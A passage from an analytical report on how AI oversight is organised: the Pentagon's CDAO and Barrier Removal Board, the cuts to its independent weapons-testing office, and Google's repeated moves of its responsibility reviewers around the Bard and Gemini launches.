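The CDAO disputed part of this, arguing that it already had guidance for carrying out its strategy and was following it through a working group. The group's meetings drew people from 44 organizations in the spring of 2024. The CDAO also proposed a different explanation for any trouble, that the department's "organizationally siloed structure" could lead components to use AI unevenly. The inspector general declined to adopt that wording because the evaluation had not examined the matter and had no evidence for it. The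 CDAO later received its charter, which GAO cites in its 2026 audit.

### The council that stopped meeting

For its 2026 audit, GAO surveyed 10 components, ranging from the Army, Navy and Air Force to Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI use each. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the true total was probably higher. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the auditors cautioned that the sample cannot show how common any problem is across the department.

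On paper the components had done a fair amount. EconoTimes reports that nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and that seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. The answers about particular systems were less reassuring:

- Four of the 10 respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI priorities.
- Four said their office had not identified operational risks, while six said it had.
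- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after it went into use.

The answer about requirements is probably the most serious. Requirements state what a military system must do, and testers check the system against them. If no requirement covers reliability in snow, a system that fails in snow can still pass testing.

Some difficulties had little to do with anyone's position in the hierarchy. In Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and an Air Force respondent said that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms of their proprietary models. Even a fully independent reviewer with direct access to the secretary would struggle to examine a model whose maker keeps it closed.

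The working council, which should have helped with such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, according to Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes. So the people who ran the council were still working on AI risk, but they had stopped bringing the components together.

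Bot Mutiny quotes the audit as saying that officials from four components reported running into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan. Air Force officials were building their own governance structure and struggled to obtain practices that other components had already worked out. The officials mostly described losing time and the chance to learn from others' experience. The council does not approve systems, so no review stopped when it did, and neither account mentions a hazard that one component knew about and another missed. But a federated arrangement has few other places for the services to learn from one another, and auditors would have difficulty finding a missed warning of that kind afterwards.

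The council still had no charter after it resumed, so nobody had set its duties or how often it should meet. The auditors thought it "at risk of lapsing again". It had lapsed the first time without anyone deciding to abolish it. If a charter required, say, six meetings a year, somebody would at least have to explain a missed one.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that a 2023 memo authorized 10 Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including an ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 of the 378 known uses. The components examine the individual systems, but three people would find it hard to notice which components were doing it badly.

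By April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished. The 35 finished lines were about 55 percent of the total. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this progress with the department's targets of 76 percent by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84 percent by the end of fiscal 2026.

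Even finishing all 64 lines of effort would not have shown whether the systems were any safer, because writing a policy and testing a weapon's software each count as one line. Bureaucracy Times reports that the CDAO tracked which tasks were complete but had no measure of whether Responsible AI was being put into practice.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs, and the department agreed to both.

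### The Barrier Removal Board

The department's leaders changed the office's priorities while the auditors were still at work. In a January 9, 2026 memo setting out a new AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the CDAO to get the latest commercial models to military users within 30 days of their public release and to measure how fast its seven leading projects moved. Future funding was to depend mainly on how much people used each system and what it did for their missions.

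In the memo's section on "blockers", Hegseth ordered the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which would meet monthly and have "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The board cannot waive requirements that Congress has written into law. But much of what the department requires of its AI comes from its own policies, and the board can waive any of those, including rules on testing.

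It is less clear how far Hegseth considered testing itself a blocker. He called for eliminating "blockers to" data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and several other things, as well as "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding." That could mean removing whatever delays tests, such as a shortage of test sites, or removing tests that delay the use of a system. His speech three days later, reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, has the same ambiguity. Holland & Knight told its clients to expect shorter timelines for testing and authorization, which fits both readings. The board has the power to waive under either reading.

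The structure is unusual because it centralizes the power to remove a check rather than the power to stop a system. The board can let a system proceed after a tester or security official has held it up. This gives project leaders a second chance after a refusal, which in Sah and Stiglitz's model raises the share of unsafe systems that get through. Their figures do not apply exactly, because the board decides whether a requirement is worth the delay and may never consider whether the system is safe.

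Michael, who sets up the board, is also the CDAO's superior and receives monthly reports on how fast its leading projects are moving. So he has authority over both a main builder of the department's shared AI and the waivers that could help it build faster. A conscientious official could handle both, but nobody has the job of arguing against a waiver.

The memo also makes it easier to escalate delays than safety concerns. A component that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, and he can take the matter to the deputy secretary. The board can escalate any blocker "for immediate resolution". The unclassified text has no equivalent deadline or route for a tester who thinks a system is unsafe.

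In the same memo, Hegseth gave Responsible AI a different meaning. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". In his speech, he defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. Under the 2020 principles, systems were also supposed to be traceable and governable, and the 2022 plan was meant to build in those qualities from design to retirement. Hegseth told the CDAO, which was supposed to finish the 64 lines of effort, to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo, including the policies behind that work.

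### Faster delivery, and what it might cost

Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move under Michael had let the office concentrate on delivering AI, partly because it no longer had to maintain its own business office. He acknowledged that people had worried about "moving AI down", but thought the change had made AI more prominent.

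There is some evidence of speed. GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025, four months after the move. Michael said its users grew from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. That is fast growth, even though a free tool recommended by leadership gains users easily. But user growth measures adoption, and it would look the same whether the reviews behind the platform were careful or hurried.

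The memo's supporters can also argue that frequent use tests a system. Hegseth wanted operators to get new systems, with feedback "within days not years". Soldiers who use a program every week in exercises may find faults that a formal test would miss or take a year to find. This works best for mistakes that users can see and that do little harm, such as a badly drafted report, and much less well for rare failures in combat, where the first clear sign may be a death.

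Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and JAIC's first director, objected to the move itself. When an office that reported to the secretary or deputy secretary is moved lower in the Pentagon, he said, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." He was complaining about the standing of AI in general, and he and Mapes disagree over whether the CDAO can still get things done. Neither was talking about safety review. An office with more standing might insist on better testing, or it might push its own systems through faster.

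The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, also once reported to the research and engineering chief, and senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could consider the same for the CDAO. The comparison is reasonable for influence, but the unit's job was to get products adopted, and it had no review role that the arrangement could have weakened.

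Legal commentators have criticized the strategy more than the move. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a commentary in a government contracts journal, argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. It also argues that the department gave its officials more discretion while retirements, buyouts and layoffs reduced the number of procurement staff with the experience to use it well. The "any lawful use" clause adds to the remaining staff's work, because suppliers can no longer restrict what their models do, which leaves the government to manage the risk. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) likewise finds contracts inadequate for governing military AI.

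The capacity argument is the stronger of the two. Waiving a rule can be reasonable, since any large bureaucracy has rules that no longer serve a purpose, and a board that discards duplicate paperwork could leave reviewers more time for dangerous systems. But telling a useless rule from a useful one takes expertise, and three people in a division meant for 10 cannot supply much of it. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or record what a waived test would have checked, so outsiders have no good way of knowing whether the rules it has been discarding were useful.

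### How much was due to the reporting line

The dates do not support a history of decline in which the department demoted its AI office and then the council stopped meeting, the posts stood empty and the plan fell behind.

The council stopped meeting in late 2024, when the CDAO still reported to the deputy secretary and the Biden administration was in office. It resumed in August 2025, the same month the CDAO was demoted. The demotion cannot have caused the lapse, and there is no sign that it ended the lapse either, since the officials' explanation concerned competing work.

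The plan was also late before the move. Bureaucracy Times gives the department's target for fiscal 2024 as 56 percent, or 36 lines of effort. In April 2026 only 35 were complete. Unless the CDAO had reopened some finished lines, it must have missed the target in September 2024, eleven months before Feinberg's memo. The size of that shortfall would show how much progress the office made afterward. If it had finished 34 lines by then, almost all progress stopped over the next year and a half, but if it had finished only 20, the work continued at a fair pace under both superiors.

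The survey cannot show the effects of the move because it ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and closed on the day Feinberg signed his memo. The answers about missing requirements and uncertain monitoring describe the old arrangement. EconoTimes notes that the summaries of the 10 cases include information up to March 2026, but these updates do not substitute for a second survey.

The evidence for an effect of restructuring is strongest for the vacancies. CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill empty posts while the office reorganized after the move. This explains why the posts stayed empty, but not how they became empty. The published figures do not include the number of filled posts in August 2025. Problems with the AI workforce also predate the move. GAO had earlier recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce,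 and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

Staff cuts are a rival explanation. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the department lost about 10 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects. The CDAO's losses were more visible than most. It closed its technology directorate, which had an allocation of more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, and lost many senior leaders and technical staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*. A CDAO official said the closure would have little effect because each of the other directorates had its own technical staff. In the same year the department also cut its independent weapons-testing office, which was in a different part of the hierarchy and had not moved, so it is hard to blame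 the CDAO's cuts on its superior.

The new strategy is another separate cause. Hegseth signed it himself, and he could have ordered the same emphasis on speed if the CDAO had still reported to his deputy. The move may have made the strategy easier to carry out, since the board and the office it helps now have the same superior. This is probably the new structure's most important effect on safety review, and it would not show up in figures on vacancies or council meetings. The officials' own case is also weaker because GenAI.mil had the secretary's personal backing and ready-to-use commercial models, and might have grown just as fast under the old arrangement.

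The 2022 merger had clearer effects than the 2025 move. Combining four organizations directly caused the 60 orphaned documents and contributed to the infrastructure dispute. Neither problem was resolved quickly, even though the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. It seems that a finished charter would have helped the CDAO more than its high position did.

The Pentagon's record does not show whether fewer warnings reach the top when reviewers move further from it, as the theory predicts. The move added a level between the CDAO and the deputy secretary, but no auditor has counted the warnings that arrived before and after. The department could narrow the question considerably by publishing the dates on which the seven posts fell vacant and a list of the requirements that the Barrier Removal Board has waived, both of which it presumably has.

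## The Pentagon's independent weapons testers

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees how the Army, Navy, Air Force and other components test their weapons. It does not build or buy weapons itself, whereas the Pentagon's AI office both runs systems and advises on their risks. Weapons review is therefore centralized while development is spread across the department. DOT&E is required by statute, so a secretary of defense cannot abolish it by memo or put it under the officials who buy weapons.

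Congress created the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office in 1983. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both critics of his changes to the office, trace its creation to scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

### What the office can and cannot stop

In operational testing, typical military users try out a weapon under realistic combat conditions. The director sets policy for these tests and reviews them. The office also monitors live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives a hit and how much damage it can do.

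The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, makes the director and staff independent of all officials responsible for acquisition. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The director can take a concern to the secretary or deputy secretary without anyone's approval, see any departmental record the job requires, and send observers to any operational test.

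Under another part of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, major programs, mostly the very expensive ones, cannot start operational testing until the director approves the test plan in writing. After testing, the director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department cannot make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production (small early batches) until the secretary and the defense committees in Congress have that report.

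An unfavorable report does not by itself stop a weapon program, however. Suppose the target-recognition program that mistakes trucks in snow goes into a new missile. The director can reject a test plan that includes no snow, and can later report that the missile is unsuitable for winter combat. Once Congress has the report, this law no longer prevents the department from ordering thousands. The department can also buy or deploy the missile before the report is finished, in which case the director must report as soon as practicable. The office can therefore block test plans and delay full production until it reports, but its findings about the weapon are only advisory.

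That advice is hard to weaken. The committees must receive the same report as the secretary, who can attach comments but cannot edit it, so no manager between the director and Congress can change "three in two hundred" to "rare". The director must also send Congress an annual report on testing, with an unclassified version if the original is restricted. But the program under test pays for the testing, so its managers have a financial reason to resist a longer trial.

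### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganization. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. It also required contractor support to end within seven days. Hegseth put the office's senior executives on leave and chose Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties.

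Reports of the size of the cut differ because they use different starting staff counts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's count of 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the staff at 94, including 82 civilians, and quotes a defense official who called the cut "more than 50%". The cut was 76 percent of authorized civilian posts.

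The office later regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorized civilian posts by unit but covers 89 of the original 126, perhaps because the reorganization abolished some units.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
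| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit has recovered to nearly its old size, while the land unit has about a quarter of its former posts.

The office also lost more than civilian posts. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Even if each of the 96 posts cost $300,000, cutting them would save less than $30 million, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, presumably contractors. One of the office's contractors was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplied analysts and managed the department's raw test data.

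### The department's reasons

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. DefenseScoop quoted him as wanting troops to "get what they need faster". In November 2025 he described the wider policy as accepting more "acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, 2026). The argument is serious because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon as well as from using a faulty one. If the services already test a weapon thoroughly, a second set of reviewers may add little.

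The department has offered little evidence that this was true of its own testing office. By May 2026 it had not given Congress a justification for the cuts or a required analysis of their effects, according to Warren's office, which cites GAO. The department has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

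*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who gave another explanation. They said the order was at least partly a response to the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project. If they are right, the office lost staff at least partly for doing its job, but the sources' positions and motives are unknown.

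Involving testers early can also save time without cutting reviewers. A tester who sees a missile's design can ask how snow would affect it before the manufacturer has built anything. In December 2025 GAO identified early involvement as a leading practice and recommended that the department update its test policies. Warren's office wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the audit's 13 recommendations.

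### What GAO found

GAO audited the reorganization from January to June 2026. Its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order and reviewed documents from the testing office and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They interviewed officials from the testing office, the deputy secretary's office and the department's personnel service. They did not retest any weapons, so the audit is evidence about the office's capacity to find faults, not how many it missed.

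The office had 173 programs on its oversight list in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. The list had held between 237 and 266 programs in each of the previous four years. Military Times reports that some programs left because they had finished testing, some because they were cancelled or merged, and some because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Cancelled programs don't need review, so the drop of 92 overstates the loss of useful oversight. The removals that matter are active programs the office would have kept if it had more staff.

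Each person had more work even though the list was shorter. There were about two listed programs per authorized civilian post before the order and nearly four in January 2026. These ratios are rough because they include administrative staff and leave out contractors. The action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in fields they did not know, or both. They had particular gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving an enemy's sensors.

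The order also disrupted their work. When the support contract stopped, action officers had trouble getting test data for about two months and lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work. The legal right to see every record is of limited use to reviewers without a working database or a suitable place to read the records.

The office lost rank as well as people. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to a two-star general. Lower-grade action officers with no supervisory authority took on these roles alongside their existing work. GAO found that the deputies' old rank had helped the office persuade the services that it mattered in testing decisions. The director told GAO he was trying to make the deputy roles senior supervisory posts, though still below executive rank.

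GAO did credit the changes with streamlining some processes. The office gained a technical director and a unit for space and strategic warfare, and it restructured its oversight procedures. But GAO does not identify in its summary any process that became faster or give a figure for time saved, so it is hard to weigh this benefit against the loss of capacity.

The action officers said the cuts had increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They know the work best, but they had also just lost colleagues and had reason to stress the damage. Military Times notes that GAO's finding concerned this risk and not a confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because only a year has passed and undocumented faults would not appear in the records.

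The department's published figures don't show the growing backlog that the queue calculation would predict after such a loss of staff, probably because the testing office took on fewer programs and spread its staff more thinly. Both changes make it more likely that testers will miss a risk.

### The fast-track gap

Many new weapons reach the forces through the "middle tier of acquisition," a fast track that the office does not have to review. Under the U.S. Code, its rapid prototyping branch is meant to field a working prototype within five years, and its rapid fielding branch uses proven technology to deliver new systems in quantity.

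According to PolicyRisk's summary of the definition, a program normally counts as major if the department expects it to need more than $1 billion for research and testing or $4.5 billion for procurement. But fast-track programs are exempt, so they do not automatically need a director-approved test plan or a report to Congress before full production.

Fast-track programs still need some testing, because the law requires a process for evaluating rapid prototypes in an operational environment. But if the service that wants the weapon runs that process, the evaluators are embedded reviewers. The action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could choose the fast track to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO's summary identifies no program that did so, but the services have the same incentive as a team that can choose its reviewer in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

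In February 2026 the testing office had 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs on its oversight list, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand oversight of such programs. Showing whether the 2025 cuts caused the gap would require a comparable figure from before the order. The other 95 or so programs may still have been tested.

The director can narrow the gap without a new law. The statute lets the director designate additional programs as major for the office's purposes, and the rules on test plans and reports cover those programs too. But each designation adds work, and the office has fewer people to do it. Hegseth also ordered the office to drop all "non-statutory" functions, an order that could easily be used to cut oversight that the law permits but does not require.

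The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the reporting rule for a major program, because the rule is in statute. A fast-track program lacks that protection unless the director designates it.

### How far this affects AI

GAO's audit covers weapons in general. It does not show how many of the 173 listed programs or the unlisted fast-track programs use AI, so it does not prove that the department's AI now gets less testing.

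The office's coverage of AI may be thin. The definition of a major program excludes some software programs and sorts the rest mainly by cost, as JAIC's old $15 million threshold did. The office may therefore fully review AI as part of an expensive missile but not review the same software on a cheap drone.

The reorganization's effect on AI expertise is also uncertain. It abolished a directorate whose duties included emerging technologies, but the directorate's staff may not have worked much on AI, and the nearly restored cyber unit may have some of the relevant skills. Comparing the 378 known AI uses with the oversight list would be a good start, although an inventory may miss AI built into a larger weapon.

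### Independence without enough staff

Hegseth removed three-quarters of the office's authorized civilian posts without needing to change the statute. The law makes the director independent of the officials who buy weapons, but the secretary controls the office's budget request. The testers therefore review the services' programs independently while depending on a secretary who has made speed a priority for the whole department.

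Before the order, the U.S. Code already required the director to have "sufficient professional staff", but it set no number, which left room to argue that 30 civilians were enough. In December 2025 Congress also required the secretary to request a sufficient budget and to fund support from outside research centers, but it again left "sufficient" undefined.

On July 30, 2026, the office also removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group that has campaigned against the cuts. The department said it did this to strengthen "operational security". The files were still on the site on August 17 for anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO has since republished them. The director must still report to Congress. But because the office cannot veto a weapon, it depends on other people reading and acting on its findings,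 which are now harder for the public to find.

GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programs and whether the director has enough authority over staffing. These questions are best answered together because if Congress added the roughly 95 unlisted fast-track programs to the 173 already on the list, the office would oversee about as many programs as it did in 2024, with little more than a third as many authorized civilian posts.

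## Google: responsibility staff moved into the AI lab and out again

Google has centralized AI development more than the Pentagon has. In 2023 it merged its two main AI research groups into one laboratory, Google DeepMind, and in 2024 it moved its remaining model-builders there. That year it also moved some of its responsibility staff, who study and test for the harms AI can do, into the laboratory. In August 2026 it told employees that about 90 responsibility staff would leave the laboratory for Global Affairs, the division that runs lobbying and public policy.

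### Two laboratories and several sets of reviewers

Before the merger, Google Brain was part of the company's research division, Google Research. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, had a good deal of autonomy and reviewed its own work. DeepMind (2022) described an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, policy staff and specialists in safety and security, according to The Next Web (2023). The committee had a wide range of expertise, but it was internal, so its members were embedded reviewers.

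The rest of Google had a central team called Responsible Innovation, created in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The team checked projects against the AI Principles, Google's rules on how it would and would not use AI. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a review could end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. If a new application might affect several product areas, the Advanced Technology Review Council made the final decision. Its members were senior executives from research, product and business. Cloud and Health had their own committees.

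Most teams could choose whether to consult the responsibility reviewers. Two employees told Bloomberg that reviews were almost entirely voluntary (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023). The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) says the company reviewed all its generative AI projects. But Dave (2024), in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, found that most teams still did not have to seek the reviewers' guidance, whereas every project had to pass a privacy review. Both statements can be true if most teams were not building generative AI. But a team with another kind of risky product could avoid the responsibility reviewers by not asking for their guidance.

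The reviewers were also getting busier. Google counted more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, and Dave put the team at about 30 people. If they all did reviews without outside help, each had to finish one about every three weeks. These counts are uncertain because Google wrote in 2022 of "thousands" of reviews since 2019. That is hard to reconcile with fewer than 250 in 2022 unless the earlier years were much busier or the company changed what it counted. To handle the growth, Google began checking early product designs through its ordinary company-wide launch process.

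### Imagen and Bard

Responsible Innovation's reviews led to restrictions, at least in 2022. When its reviewers considered Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, they recognized that pictures of people could include deepfakes, pornography and demeaning stereotypes. Google therefore blocked pictures of people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because other companies' models allowed such pictures. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces, showed that existing software could detect the photorealistic ones, and relaxed the rule to allow people who did not look real. Google still decided against releasing Imagen to the public without more safeguards, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

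In March 2023, two of the team's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard, the company's first answer to ChatGPT, because it gave dangerous or false answers despite its safeguards. An employee who tested Bard had found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. People familiar with the review told *The New York Times* that Jen Gennai, the team's director, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, as Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) recounts.

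Gennai, by contrast, said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. She also told the *Times* that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead. The two accounts differ on the list of risks, but neither suggests that the leaders received the advice to block Bard. If reviewers may list risks but not recommend against a launch, the people who have examined a product most closely cannot tell the decision-makers that they think the risks are too great.

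Many people inside Google knew about the faults. In February an employee had posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. The leaders probably knew roughly what was wrong and accepted the risk. Bloomberg traced this to the "code red" that management declared in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared. Gennai told her team that a fairness score of 80 or 85 percent, instead of 99, might now be enough for a launch. Safety and ethics staff said that the company had told them not to get in the way of generative AI products, and that speaking up had become futile.

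Bloomberg's story relies on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Others at the company thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The reviewers' work also led Google to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns so that people would not mistake it for a human.

During 2022 Google also moved its Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, for what it called "more centralized governance". The office is part of Global Affairs, and Dave reports that some team members feared the move would shift their work towards protecting Google and away from protecting consumers. The team was therefore already in Global Affairs when it reviewed Bard, and the AI lab's responsibility staff would join the same division in 2026. Although the team was outside the units that built products, its recommendation on Bard went no further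 than its own director.

That is only one case, and the transfer came within months of ChatGPT's release, so it is impossible to separate their effects. Competition is the likelier explanation, because Google had a similar group of reviewers for Imagen and for Bard, and the biggest change between the two was how much its leaders wanted to launch.

### One laboratory for all the models

In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", Fortune (2023) reported.

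The merger also changed who reviewed the most powerful models. According to Dave, the ethical review of Gemini, the merged laboratory's flagship, went to Google DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council instead of Responsible Innovation. Google had centralized development and, for these models, made review less independent. It could have merged the laboratories and kept a team outside the merged lab in charge of review, but DeepMind had reviewed its own work for years, so self-review may have seemed natural.

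In January 2024 Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team. About 90 percent of the staff went to Trust and Safety, the team that fights abuse of Google's services, and the rest stayed in the compliance office. Gennai left her post the same month. A spokesperson said the change put the team at the center of work already built into product reviews, but declined to explain how Google would handle AI reviews after the change. Some of the staff said nobody had told them how the reviews would work.

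The Responsible AI teams, which studied fairness and related harms, had remained in Google Research. Google had put them under one executive, Marian Croak, in February 2021 (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). This followed the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, and a dispute with the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. In April 2024 Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In the same memo he moved all the remaining model-building teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind.

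Pichai wrote that the changes would make responsibility clearer and improve the flow of information between models, products and users. The changes followed a public controversy over biased responses from Gemini, as Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* notes. There is a good practical case for them, because a researcher inside the laboratory can examine a model before it is finished, when the builders can still change its training. Since one laboratory now supplied the models for products across Google, both its repairs and any faults it missed would reach all of those products.

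The reorganization moved the teams into the unit whose models they studied. Pichai presented the whole reorganization as a way to "simplify decisions and help us work better and faster", and his memo contained no safeguard for researchers whose findings would slow a model down. This may matter little for a researcher who suggests better training data, but it matters more for one who thinks the model should be delayed. Dessein's result on delegation suggests that insiders should not make that kind of decision.

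In the 2024 changes, researchers who studied models moved next to the teams building them, while most of the people who had reviewed products joined a central team outside the lab.

### Who can refuse a release

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) describes two of Google's councils and sets out the laboratory's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes three more parts of the system.

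| Body | Members | Role | Missing from Google's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council, in the laboratory | Co-chaired in 2025 by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, senior director of responsibility | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles; advises teams | The other members; whether it can block a project |
| AGI Safety Council, in the laboratory | Led in 2025 by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Analyses AGI risk and recommends safety measures | The other members; whether anyone must answer its recommendations |
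| Launch Review forum, in the laboratory | Not named | Approves model releases | How it votes; how often it refuses or delays a model; who can overrule it |
| Central application reviews | Unnamed experts, alongside review forums for particular applications | Examine products built on the models | Which products need a full review; who settles disagreements |
| AGI Futures Council, for the whole company | Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board | Advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks | Which directors; how often it meets; whether it sees test results |

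Google says that only one of the five, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases. The forum belongs to the laboratory that builds the models. This resembles the insurer with one laboratory and embedded testers, except that the laboratory also decides whether to release. As chief executive, Pichai can presumably overrule that decision, but he would first have to hear about the problem.

It is unclear how the forum relates to the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council was responsible for reviewing Gemini in late 2023, but Google mentions only the forum in its 2026 account of the bodies that govern launches. The forum may have taken over the council's work on releases, or it may receive the council's findings and make the decision, in which case a concern could be lost between the two bodies.

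The application reviews let Google check a model again once it is part of a product, using reviewers from a different part of the company. However, a product reviewer who finds a fault in the underlying model probably cannot fix it. The reviewer can either ask the product team to add a filter or send the problem back to the lab, which may already have approved the same model for many other uses.

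The AGI Futures Council comes closest to involving people outside management, because some of its members are Alphabet directors. But those directors serve alongside the managers whose decisions they oversee, and the council only makes recommendations. Its subjects include scientific "moonshots" and the benefits of AGI as well as technical safety. Google does not describe it as having the independence of internal audit in the three-lines model.

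Before releasing Gemini 3, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. Google also reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team, which tries to make the company's models misbehave, completed over 350 exercises in 2025. It does not say how many of those exercises changed a release.

### A new head for the laboratory

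On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app teams. He is therefore responsible for both the models and the product that most visibly depends on them.

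The laboratory was under pressure to release models faster. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the change followed delayed models and a series of prominent departures. In *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, four people said bureaucracy had made Google slower than its rivals. Two of them also blamed limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders. Google declined to comment on these claims.

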